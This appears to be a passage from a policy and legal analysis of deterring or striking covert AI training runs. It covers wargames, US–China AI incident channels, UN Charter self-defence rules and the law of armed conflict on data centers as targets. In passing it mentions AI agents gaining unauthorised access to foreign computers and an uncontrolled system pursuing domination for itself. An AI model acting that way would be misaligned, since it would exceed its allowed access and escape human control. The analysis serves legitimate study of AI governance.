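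Analysts disagree about whether speed is dangerous in general. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI in which states misjudge each other, and that a faster, more transparent race could be safer. Brundage thinks the pace itself makes companies and countries neglect safety and security. They may disagree less about a covert run than about the race as a whole, because a hidden project that speeds up under threat becomes faster but not more transparent.

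### Evidence from games

In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis joined or followed, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects, but even missile strikes did not halt them. This may be the worst result for escalation, because a rival that has already accepted the political consequences of an attack still faces the project it feared and has a reason to try something stronger.

Intelligence Rising is a longer-running game in which teams play governments and AI companies. Its developers drew lessons from 43 games over about four years. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to keep the leader from deploying transformative AI, and the developers have grown more concerned about this. Disrupting the supply of chips in these games slowed AI progress but did not stop it, and made the situation less stable.

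In both sets of games, interference tended to delay AI without ending the contest. This is weaker evidence than it seems. The organisers of a tabletop exercise usually decide how much damage an attack does, so the result may partly reflect their assumptions about checkpoints and spare chips. The players' decision to attack is better evidence, though people drawn to an AI strategy game are probably more inclined than most officials to believe that AI is worth going to war over.

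The number of games is also small. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* finds that most wargames described as analytic have too few controls and don't properly quantify statistical significance. Even if missile strikes failed to stop AI in all five of a set of games, the result would not be conclusive, because strikes that worked 45 percent of the time would still fail five times in a row about once in 20 sets. The article argues that there is more value in how and why players reach their decisions, including which intelligence they ignore and whether working in a team makes them more aggressive.

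These limits also apply to Breakwater, a two-player game about instability in the US–China AI rivalry that RAND released in April 2026. Planners can use a game to find a route to war they had overlooked, but not to estimate how likely real leaders, who would have to live with the consequences, would be to take it.

### A hair trigger, or a race without rules?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned that MAIM would make the two powers watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Because neither would know when the critical moment had come, the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a warning Mazarr repeats in his later essay. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates this danger, and that a race without agreed rules is worse.

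A mathematical model from RAND gives their reply some support. In the model, which compares the perceived benefits of getting AGI first with the perceived risks, incentives favour racing until states have a way to coordinate. This result doesn't depend on anyone adopting MAIM as a doctrine.

Even if states would race without Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the doctrine could still make the race more dangerous. If both sides treated sabotage as a normal response, each attack might be less likely to cause a war, but there would probably be more attacks. For example, if the risk per attack halved but the number of attacks tripled, the expected number of wars would rise by half. Nobody knows the real figures, and the doctrine might also deter some of the projects that would provoke attacks.

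The risk of escalation may depend on the order in which states adopt the parts of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A government can already build cyber weapons and prepare access to foreign networks on its own, but inspections and an agreed escalation ladder need its rival's consent, which could take years. The United States and China could therefore be ready to attack each other's AI projects at short notice well before they have the safeguards that are supposed to make that readiness tolerable.

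### Brakes on escalation

A shared escalation ladder helps only if both sides agree on how severe each act is. An attacker might consider cutting a cluster's power milder than bombing it, while the victim, with hospitals on the same grid, sees the power cut as an attack on civilians. A similar problem arose in the Cold War, when American strategists devised elaborate steps for limited nuclear war but Soviet officials publicly rejected the idea that such a war could stay limited.

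An attack on a remote data center would probably kill fewer people, which would reduce the pressure to retaliate. But some remote places are close to nuclear weapons. China's newer missile silos are in thinly populated parts of Gansu, Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, regions where it is also building data centers. Chinese radar operators might mistake missiles heading toward a data center there for an attack on the silos. The risk of escalation would be lower at a site far from both cities and nuclear forces, but a covert developer has no reason to choose a location that makes an attack less risky.

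Inspections address misreading more directly. In the formula for early attacks, a standing inspection team would shorten the wait for confirmation and keep s₂ close to s₁. Getting governments to admit inspectors is difficult, however. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND and Perry World House collection, place AI in an arms control "dead zone", because its military and civilian uses are so similar that inspectors could tell them apart only by looking deep into a country's secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example with separate hardware or watermarks. This might prevent some confusion about projects run openly, but a developer hiding a cluster won't label what runs on it.

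### The US–China channel on AI incidents

Hotlines are the easiest way to slow escalation, and the only one the United States and China have started to build for AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The talks did not cover US controls on chip exports. Huxiu links the proposal to the cargo ship story, which CNN had published two days earlier, but its only evidence is the timing, and neither government has confirmed a link.

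After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping on 25 September, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), it also announced a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of what Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". The announcement gave no opening date for the channel and, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom, did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to share.

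The experts VOA interviewed suggested several triggers for a warning between the two governments. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely one was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents.

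Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from an account linked to Chinese state television, described what China hoped to settle in its November AI talks with the United States. The two governments would work on common categories of risk and decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what would happen if a government failed to report one. Deadlines would matter in a crisis because a warning is of little use once the other side has retaliated.

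Progress since then is hard to judge. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, which cited the official text, Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the countries were creating a direct line to notify each other quickly of serious incidents involving their models. etnet's *美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制，防範共同風險及避免誤解* (2026) described the mechanism as already established. Report's version is probably more reliable because it is based on the official text. United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue would be on 27 November.

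Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should never carry out major military actions autonomously, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. China's account of the meeting mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. A firm rule would at least prohibit automatic retaliation for a suspected attack on a cluster, though a person could still act on a false report written by a chatbot.

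A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want the United States and China to make a habit of talking before an emergency. The two countries' record so far is poor. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Even if both sides answered, the channel Bessent described would be for reporting problems with one's own models. It could help if American AI agents broke into a Chinese cluster by accident, provided Washington shared enough evidence to make its denial of sabotage believable, since a real saboteur would deny it too. The channel would be much less useful on day 81 of the example run, because the developer's government could not ask who had destroyed its covert cluster without admitting that it had one.

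## When international law permits force to stop a run

The developer's government would probably call the attack on day 80 illegal, and it would have a strong case. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force to maintain or restore peace (Article 42), and states can defend themselves or an ally against an armed attack (Article 51). A state that claims self-defence has to report its actions to the Council, and according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), it also bears the burden of justifying them. Reporting would expose a saboteur who wants the victim to blame ordinary faults.

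The UN Security Council could act before anyone had attacked, since it only has to find a threat to international peace. In 2014 it found that the Ebola epidemic in West Africa was such a threat, so it could presumably find the same of a covert training run. But the United States and China can each veto any resolution aimed at them.

The Charter's ban also covers threats. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, said that it is unlawful to threaten force that would be unlawful to use. A government that threatened to bomb any large hidden cluster might breach the Charter before the developer had switched on any chips. Governments often make vague threats with few legal consequences, so the ban on threats alone would probably not stop anyone. But it means that MAIM needs a legal basis for the threat as well as for the attack.

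No court has ruled on the use of force against an AI project, and legal scholars have written little about it. *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), a symposium in a US Naval War College journal, includes articles by Russell Buchan, Katie Johnston and Marco Roscini on how the rules apply when states use AI in resorting to force. Whether a state may use force to stop another from building AI is a separate question, which lawyers have to answer by analogy, mostly with nuclear programmes.

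### Whether training can be an armed attack

In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the ICJ judged whether an operation was an armed attack by its "scale and effects". According to International Law Blog (2026), the weapon and the motive don't matter for this test. On day 80, the example run has had no harmful effect on any other country, so it can't be an armed attack. Even if the model were purely military, its owner would only be arming itself, and the court held in the same case that no rule limits a state's weapons unless the state has accepted that rule.

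The attacker would have to argue instead that the run was about to lead to an attack. In 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that supplied rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later set the classic standard for this argument when he wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means and no moment of deliberation". The rival in the example run would struggle to meet this standard because it spends 14 days deliberating and could have tried diplomacy or sanctions first.

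Weller (2026), in *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force*, gives a modern version of this narrow view, in which a state may strike first only when its opponent has decided to attack and has forces ready to do so immediately. Weller's example is Israel's strike on Egypt in 1967. A partly trained model is hardly a force ready to attack, and its owners may not have decided what to do with it.

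Even this narrow right is disputed. ANU Reporter notes that neither the Security Council nor the ICJ has clearly endorsed it. Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law, told Middle East Eye that some states accept the right when an attack is imminent, while others, especially in the Global South, do not.

### Broader readings of imminence

Some lawyers think that a strict focus on timing makes no sense for nuclear weapons, because a country may be unable to defend itself after a nuclear strike. In *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* (Articles of War, 2025), Nicholas Tsagourias argues on these grounds that Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 was lawful. He relies on the Chatham House and Bethlehem Principles, which judge imminence by several factors. He says that the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia have adopted this broader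 reading.

The table compares his case with the example run, assuming that the two states are the United States and China.

| Factor | Iran in June 2025, according to Tsagourias | The example run |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity of the threat | A nuclear strike could destroy Israel | Possibly extreme, but only in theory |
| Capability | Material for a few warheads, months from a weapon | An unfinished model with uncertain military uses |
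| Past attacks | Repeated attacks by Iran and its proxies | None for decades |
| Signs of intent | Leaders called for Israel's destruction | Probably none |
| Later chances to act | Israel said this was its last | Few, since the developer can copy a finished model |

The last row is the attacker's best argument, because day 89 might be the last chance to keep the finished model from existing. But the broader reading requires a reason to think that the state will use the model to attack, not only that it is about to acquire the capability. The Hamburg peace research institute IFSH wrote of Iran that the mere possibility that a state is pursuing nuclear weapons is not an imminent armed attack.

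An attack on the example run would therefore probably count as preventive force, which most international lawyers consider unlawful. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, uses the term for cases where there is no credible evidence that the target has both the capacity and the intent to attack. But the boundary is not sharp. O’Meara (2022), in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against ‘imminent’ armed attacks*, considers it practically impossible to assess such operations without a common definition of imminence. An attacker could probably find a definition that supported its case, but other states might not accept that definition.

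### Osirak and Iran as precedents

The Security Council has already judged one preventive strike on a suspected weapons project. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence. In Resolution 487, the Council unanimously condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter, recognised Iraq's right to peaceful nuclear technology and said Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions on Israel.

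The United States voted for the resolution. According to an article in Just Security, the American view was that a country may not attack another just because the other has the means to harm or even destroy it. This reasoning applies at least as well to a training run, since a general AI model has more civilian uses than a reactor.

The American government has since defended attacks on another nuclear programme, Iran's, but it didn't justify them by the programme alone. In a letter to the Security Council about the June 2025 strikes, the US Mission to the United Nations (2025) invoked the collective self-defence of Israel, said that diplomacy had failed, and cited decades of attacks by Iran and its proxies. In its *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), the mission called the new war the "latest stage" of an existing conflict. The US State Department's legal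 adviser took the same line in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026).

A state already in a conflict doesn't have to suffer a new armed attack to justify each operation, though many lawyers think each escalation must still be necessary and proportionate. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen defended applying this reasoning to the June 2025 attack on Iran in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025), while agreeing that states have no right to preventive self-defence. They later found the 2026 attack harder to justify, because there had been ceasefires in between and the earlier strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme.

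The approach wouldn't help the attacker in the example. The United States and China have not fought each other since the Korean War, and intrusions such as Volt Typhoon's fall well short of an armed attack.

Shany and Cohen also argue that the right to self-defence doesn't depend on the chance of success, since Poland could lawfully resist Germany in 1939 even though it was bound to lose. On this view, a surviving checkpoint would not in itself make a strike illegal. But Poland was resisting an invasion, while a state that strikes first has to show that force is necessary to remove a danger. That is difficult if it expects the strike to delay the model by only 40 days.

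A state that breaks these rules may face milder consequences than the legal arguments suggest. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), Shany and Cohen report that international lawyers broadly agree the 2026 attack on Iran was unlawful. Canada and Australia supported it anyway, and Germany declined to judge its legality. China and Russia condemned it. Shany and Cohen attribute the mild Western reactions partly to the Iranian government's killing of thousands of protesters that January. A state that attacked a Chinese or American data center would probably get less sympathy.

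### Superintelligence as an "act of war"

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics who call the threat of sabotage coercive mistake self-defence for aggression, because the rival's bid for total dominance is the real coercion. They also claim that such a bid can be considered an act of war, but the UN Charter uses the terms "force" and "armed attack", so their claim needs to be restated in those terms.

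The legal case for force would be strongest against a state that has announced it will dominate its rivals, has begun an intelligence recursion and will soon be able to destroy their nuclear forces. It would also be stronger if negotiations had failed, waiting would leave the rivals defenceless, and they used no more force than they needed to stop the project. The rivals could cite the ICJ's 1996 opinion, in which the judges recognised every state's right to survival and could not decide whether even the use of nuclear weapons would always be unlawful when that survival was at stake.

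This argument is serious, but the facts it depends on would rarely all be present. A state may want an overwhelming lead without planning to attack anyone. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but that did not give the Soviet Union a right to bomb American laboratories. Courting The Law's *Iran War* quotes a later case in which the ICJ held that Article 51 does not let states use force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond its strict limits.

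The argument also works badly in a race, because it would mean that two states pursuing superintelligence were attacking each other, and each could claim to be the defender. It also doesn't fit the fear of losing control, because a reckless developer isn't attacking anyone. Carayannis and Draper, two of the few scholars to discuss superintelligence alongside the Charter, worry about a war that comes after the system exists, in which a state uses it to fight for global domination or the system does so for itself.

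Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change, but the law would probably change slowly, because most lawyers regard the core ban on force as a peremptory norm, which only another norm accepted by states as a whole can modify. Most countries have no advanced AI project and little reason to let the few that have one attack more freely.

Shany and Cohen discuss a possible exception to the law, a right of "self-preservation" against existential threats, which would come closer to what Hendrycks and Khoja need. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, a reply to Shany and Cohen, rejects their premise that the attack on Iran was an understandable response to a failing legal system. The exception would be especially risky for AI because a government could invoke it based on its own forecast about an unfinished model.

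### Sabotage below the level of force

Hacking can also count as force. Australia, Estonia, France and the United States judge whether a hack does so mainly by its consequences, according to International Law Blog. *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024) treats the use of force and the armed attack as separate thresholds. A cyberattack that destroyed thousands of chips would probably be a use of force, and it might also be an armed attack. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential study of cyber law, reports that some of its experts considered Stuxnet an armed attack. Switching off a cluster's power for an hour would probably not count as force.

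An operation that falls short of force may still be unlawful. Many states say that foreign hackers who disable equipment on their territory violate their sovereignty, though the United Kingdom denies that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. International law also forbids coercive intervention in matters that a state may decide for itself, which include its AI policy unless it has agreed to limits. Sabotage meant to make a government abandon its project fits this description well. Lawyers disagree about whether sabotage can coerce a government that never notices it.

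The attacker might call its operation a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking international law. The usual conditions come from articles that the UN's International Law Commission drafted in 2001. A countermeasure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and it may not involve force. A temporary power cut could qualify much more easily than wiping every checkpoint. The injured state must also first call on the other state to comply, which would alert the developer and could prompt it to finish early. The biggest obstacle is that training a model in secret probably doesn't break international law unless a treaty prohibits it.

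A plea of necessity doesn't require the developer to have broken the law, so it better fits cases where the fear is losing control of the AI. It can excuse an unlawful act that was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. One of the commission's examples is from 1967, when Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that had run aground off Cornwall, to burn its leaking oil. But the ship was an abandoned wreck in international waters, and the plea can't excuse force that violates the Charter.

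In a 1997 dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over a dam, the ICJ accepted that even a distant danger can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. Hungary's plea of necessity failed because the dangers it feared were too uncertain. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, which is alarming but leaves the danger far from certain. The plea also fails if the state helped to create the danger, which would be a problem for any government racing to build superintelligence. It would work best for a state that has no superintelligence project and carries out only a limited cyberattack, but such a state may not have good enough hackers.

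### What a treaty could authorise

MIRI's draft agreement tries to settle these questions in advance. Its article on Protective Actions cites Article 51 and claims that self-defence may require pre-emptive action against superintelligence. Members would agree not to treat such actions as aggression or retaliate for them, provided they were necessary and proportionate. The attacker would have to publish its target and the conditions for stopping, and could not use the operation to seize territory or change a regime.

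Consent could make a strike on a member of the AI treaty lawful. States can allow foreign forces to act on their territory, and the African Union's founding treaty gives the Union a right to intervene in member states to stop genocide. But lawyers disagree about whether consent given years earlier still counts if the government objects at the time of the strike. The AI treaty's legal effect is more certain for responses short of force, because a covert run would breach international law and other members could respond with countermeasures.

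A treaty can't take away the rights of states that never joined it. The draft treaty nevertheless allows attacks on non-members and on members that have withdrawn. To support attacks on former members, Scher and colleagues cite Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006 after it had left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But those sanctions came from the Security Council, which has authority over all UN members, and they did not authorise force. The draft's other precedents include Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes on Iran, which show that states attack weapons programmes but don't establish that such attacks are legal.

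The coalition would have a stronger legal case if it went to the Security Council, where its two leading members, the United States and China, hold vetoes. If Russia, France and Britain did not use their vetoes and nine of the fifteen members voted in favour, the Council could authorise force against a country outside the coalition. It could not authorise force against the United States or China, because either could veto the resolution.

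Under the law of treaties, an agreement is void if one side obtained it by an unlawful threat of force. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence could pressure reluctant states into agreements, but a state that accepted inspections to save its data centers from bombing could later argue that it had never been bound. A Völkerrechtsblog post on Trump's call for Iran to make a deal after the 2025 strikes had begun adds that other states must not recognize as lawful a situation created by force. The sanctions and export controls that come first in MIRI's draft would not raise this problem.

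## When an AI data center is a lawful target in war

A state that fires missiles at the example cluster on day 80 has to obey the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, as well as the UN Charter. This law limits how states fight, whatever their reasons for fighting, and binds the aggressor and the victim equally.

A first strike can start an armed conflict. Klonowska and Schmitt argue in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* that Iran's bombardment of the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which began on 28 February 2026, started an armed conflict with each of them. The wartime rules on targets therefore apply even to the rival's opening missile in the example. The law is less clear on hacking. The *Tallinn Manual* records that its experts disagreed about whether the damage from Stuxnet was enough to start an armed conflict. If sabotage doesn't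 start one, only the peacetime rules on force, intervention and sovereignty apply to it.

An attacker could follow every rule on targeting and still be guilty of aggression, because choosing a lawful target doesn't make the war lawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross made this point in a statement to a UN working group on cyber security, saying that nobody should read humanitarian law as legitimising a resort to conflict.

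### The two-part test

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, defines which objects armed forces may attack. An object is a military objective if it makes an "effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Every other object is civilian, and attacking it is forbidden.

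As a treaty, the Protocol binds only its parties, which include China, Russia and the United Kingdom. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined. But the definition and the basic rules on proportionality and precautions are also customary law, which binds all of these states. Customary law arises from what states do because they believe the law requires it. In a war between the United States and China, these customary rules would govern an attack on a data center by either side.

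The test applies to one object at a time. According to Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a primer from July 2026, a state can't declare an enemy's whole energy sector or transport network a military objective. The same must hold for an AI industry, so an attacker trying to end a country's AI development would have to justify attacking each building separately. The Modern War Institute reports that Iran declared eighteen technology companies legitimate targets, which seems to ignore this rule.

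The advantage also has to be military. The primer excludes political, economic and psychological gains, including the hope that the enemy will give up. An international claims commission for Eritrea and Ethiopia once came close to accepting that hope as a military advantage, but the primer treats this as a mistake. The rule is a problem for MAIM, because a strike can't be justified as a signal that a rival has crossed a red line, or as punishment for crossing it, unless the building is a military objective anyway.

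The fear of losing control of AI also fits the test badly. A system that nobody controls contributes nothing to the enemy's military action, and stopping it isn't an advantage over the enemy in any ordinary sense. An attacker with this fear would need a separate military reason for choosing its target.

### Whether a model in training can qualify

A cluster that is training a military model resembles a factory that is building a weapon. Klonowska and Schmitt accept that training or updating military AI can make a data center a military objective, but only if that use is ongoing or the enemy plans it, so past training alone isn't enough.

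Anthropic's Claude model reportedly helped speed up American airstrikes on Iran, and Claude was built partly at an Amazon data center in Indiana with 500,000 chips. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting law professor at Harvard, told The Intercept (2026) that whether the site is a lawful target depends on what it is being used for when the bomb hits. It could be targetable if it were then being used to improve the model that the armed forces use, for example by training it to classify objects better.

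Suppose that in the example run, a war is under way and the army will use the finished model to choose targets. The cluster probably meets both parts of the test on day 80. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* requires a concrete advantage but not an immediate one, so the attacker may count an effect that would come only after day 90.

The answer is much less certain for a general model that the army might adopt. The attacker would then have to rely on the cluster's "purpose", which means its intended future use. According to the primer, a reasonable commander must have reliable evidence that the enemy will use the object militarily. A warehouse of ordinary electronics that could go into drones remains civilian if the army hasn't bought them or otherwise secured them for military production. By analogy, the ability to produce a military model doesn't by itself make a cluster a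 target.

Two law professors at West Point, Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, read "purpose" more broadly in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026). They think a data center may be a lawful target before any armed forces use it. In their view, a contract for military use can be enough evidence of what the enemy intends, and computers with exceptionally high processing power might qualify because of that capability. They warn against presuming that any data center is a target. But nearly every cluster that could train a leading model has exceptional processing power, so if capability were enough, the requirement for evidence of intent would rule out very few of them as targets.

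Lawyers also disagree about how backups affect the military advantage of destroying a server, which matters if a checkpoint survives in another city. Alcala and Nasu say that there may be no definite advantage if the same data exists elsewhere. Klonowska and Schmitt think there is still an advantage, though a smaller one. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says that the attacker should ignore backups when assessing the advantage.

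This dispute matters less for a strike on a training cluster, because the developer also loses its chips. In the earlier example, the strike delayed the model by 40 days even though the latest checkpoint survived, and a delay that long can matter a great deal in a war. The objection is stronger against an attack on a storage site that holds only one of several copies.

### Objects that sustain a war

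The United States interprets the test to include objects that support an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability. The usual example is oil for export, because the income pays for the war. The ICRC takes the narrower view that the object must contribute to military action itself. According to the primer, most states and commentators also reject the American reading, because almost any productive business could be said to sustain a war.

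Under the American reading, a data center that sells AI services abroad might be a target even if no soldier used those services, as long as the income helped pay for the war. Under the narrower reading, it would be civilian. Adopting the American reading could expose the United States more than its rivals. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that 45 percent of the world's data centers are American, and an enemy could cite the American manual to justify bombing them.

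### Doubt about a building's use

The attacker must do everything feasible to check what a building is before attacking it. If doubt remains, under the prevailing view, the attacker must treat the building as civilian. The American manual also tells commanders to presume that it is civilian unless their information indicates otherwise.

Some doubt is always present, and Klonowska and Schmitt say that how much the law tolerates depends on circumstances including the value of the attack, its chance of success and the harm to civilians if the attacker is mistaken. In the example, a rival that skipped the 14 days of confirmation would find it hard to show that it had done everything feasible.

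Cloud computing makes it harder to check what a data center is being used for. In *Bombing Clouds*, Buzatu (2026) explains that providers move work between buildings to suit demand and keep outsiders from seeing where it goes. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that even the provider may not know what a given building supports.

This protection for civilians would also benefit a covert developer that ran its training in five commercial data centers. But states must take feasible steps to protect civilians under their control from the dangers of an attack. Moffet and Travers compare military computing in a civilian data center to a munitions factory in a residential area. A government that hid a military run among banks and hospitals could therefore be breaking the law itself, though the attacker would still have its own duties.

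### Civilian and military use in one building

A single military use can turn a whole building into a military objective, even if nearly all of its other uses are civilian. If a site has several buildings, those without any military use remain civilian. The primer also describes a minority view, which its author shares, that the civilian part of a building keeps its protection if the attacker can identify and hit only the military part.

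The attack must also be proportionate. It is unlawful if the attacker should expect civilian deaths, injuries and damage that are excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law gives no formula for comparing the harm with the advantage.

States disagree about which damage counts as civilian in this comparison. According to Klonowska and Schmitt, the United States and Israel don't count damage to the civilian parts of a building that is itself a military objective, but the ICRC does. If a missile destroyed 1,000 military servers and 9,000 civilian ones in the same hall, the United States would count no civilian damage inside the building, while the ICRC would count the loss of the 9,000 civilian servers.

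Civilian technicians inside a targeted data center keep their protection from direct attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities, and the attacker must weigh their expected deaths against the expected military advantage. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) warns that an aggressive enemy might claim that engineers who refine a model that identifies targets are taking a direct part. The ICRC's test requires a direct causal link between a person's act and the harm, which would be hard to show for someone who repairs cooling pumps or trains a general model.

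### Banks, hospitals and government services

A strike on a data center may harm its customers more than its staff. The attacker must consider reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, such as patients who would probably die because a hospital lost its records, but not inconvenience, such as civilians being unable to order food from an app.

Banking falls in between. Klonowska and Schmitt argue that the trouble people in Dubai had with their accounts would count only if it led to physical harm, such as severe hunger. They say it is unsettled whether a loss of function alone can ever count. Government services raise the same problem. A delayed court hearing is probably too minor to count, but a failure of the software that runs a city's water supply could cause disease.

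The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) says attackers must assess the harm to people who rely on the infrastructure for essential services. That seems closer to how people depend on data centers than counting only physical damage, since a bank outage that lasts for weeks can be much worse than broken windows. But an attacker can weigh only the harm it can foresee, and companies rarely publish which hospitals or banks use which data center.

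Attackers must also take feasible precautions to reduce the harm. They might strike at night, when fewer people are at work, or use a smaller weapon. In the ICRC's view, they should disable the military servers by hacking rather than with a missile if hacking would achieve the same result. The Protocol also requires an effective warning before an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances don't permit one. An attacker would say that circumstances don't permit a warning, because a warned developer could copy its checkpoints elsewhere.

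The defending state can make this easier by separating military from civilian computing. South Korea has a separate defence data center, and Klonowska and Schmitt say that a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian data or services. Hickey and colleagues note that separation may not be feasible when armed forces buy ordinary commercial services. MAIM's proposal to put data centers in remote places would reduce the danger to neighbours but not the harm to distant customers.

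### Attacks on the power supply

Disabling a power plant could well be harder to justify legally than bombing a data center, though Hendrycks suggested it as a milder alternative. A power plant that supplies a military cluster can be a military objective even if most of its electricity goes to civilians, but the attacker still has to consider the effects on those civilians.

If the example cluster took its 150 megawatts from a 1,000-megawatt power station, a strike on the station would also take 850 megawatts from other users, slightly more than San Diego uses on average. Other stations might make up the loss, but if they couldn't, hospitals, water treatment and sewage pumps might fail. A strike on the cluster's own substation would probably achieve the same military result with much less harm, so the duty to take precautions would favour it.

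Nuclear power stations have stronger protection. Article 56 of the Protocol forbids attacks on them that might release dangerous radiation and cause severe civilian losses, with narrow exceptions. States outside the Protocol have a looser duty under customary law to take particular care. These rules could matter for strikes on AI data centers, since Amazon has bought a data center campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

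### Hacking, lost function and data

The rules on proportionality and most of the rules on targets apply to "attacks", which the law defines as acts of violence. States disagree about whether a cyber operation that disables a computer without damaging it is an attack. Rule 92 of the 2017 *Tallinn Manual 2.0* defines a cyber attack as an operation likely to injure people or damage objects. Most of its experts counted a loss of function as damage if the repair required replacing physical parts. Some would also have counted a loss that operators could fix by reinstalling software.

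The ICRC considers an operation an attack if it is designed to disable a computer or network, whether or not it causes physical damage. France took a similar position in 2019, as did Costa Rica in 2023. Israel said in 2020 that an operation is an attack only if it is expected to cause physical damage or injure people.

States and experts also disagree over whether data is an "object". Most of the Tallinn experts thought it wasn't, because they took objects to be visible and tangible, and Israel agrees that it isn't. Costa Rica says that civilian data is a civilian object. In *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict*, Zhou (2026) notes wider agreement that the special protection of some objects and activities, such as medical services, extends to the data they depend on. She warns that excluding other civilian data would leave a serious gap.

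The table gives a rough judgement of which operations against the example cluster would be attacks.

| Operation | If only physical damage counts | If loss of function or data counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power for a day, with no damage | No | Probably |
| Make the chips overheat until they fail | Yes | Yes |
| Delete every checkpoint | No | Probably |
| Quietly make the model worse | No | Unclear, since the cluster still works |

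Under the Israeli view, hackers could delete the checkpoints of a purely civilian model during a war without breaking the ban on attacking civilian objects, though they would still have a general duty to take care to spare civilians. Under the ICRC's view, they would need to show that the cluster was a military objective, just as a bomber would.

States have not settled either dispute. Zhou, an ICRC legal adviser, treated both as open questions in April 2026, during international talks on new guidance. In July, the ICRC was still asking governments to discuss the limits on hacking that causes no physical damage.

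### Legal judgements on the Amazon strikes

The strikes on Amazon's data centers in March 2026 gave lawyers a real case. The most important fact is whether any armed forces were using the buildings, and nobody has publicly shown that they were. According to Hickey and colleagues, Iran said that the US military ran systems for intelligence analysis and war simulations there.

Klonowska and Schmitt doubt that the buildings held sensitive American data, because US rules generally require contractors to store defence data in the United States or on military premises. They think any military use was more likely to involve forces running AI there to get faster answers near the battlefield. They conclude that the strikes were unlawful if the buildings had no present or planned military use. If the buildings did have such a use, too little is known about the expected military advantage and civilian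 harm to judge whether the strikes were lawful.

Iranian state television said the purpose of attacking the data centers was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. If that was the reason, it would count heavily against Iran, since an attacker has to identify a building's role before bombing it. The remark may just have been badly worded.

Moffet and Travers go further and call the strikes likely war crimes. They argue that even if the data centers had some military use, the strikes might have been indiscriminate because drones can't distinguish military servers from civilian ones. This is hard to reconcile with the prevailing view that military use makes the whole building one target. Their case is stronger when they point to the lack of evidence for any military use and the many civilians who depended on the data centers. They found too little information to judge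 reported American and Israeli strikes on data centers in Tehran on 5 March.

### A remote cluster for a military model

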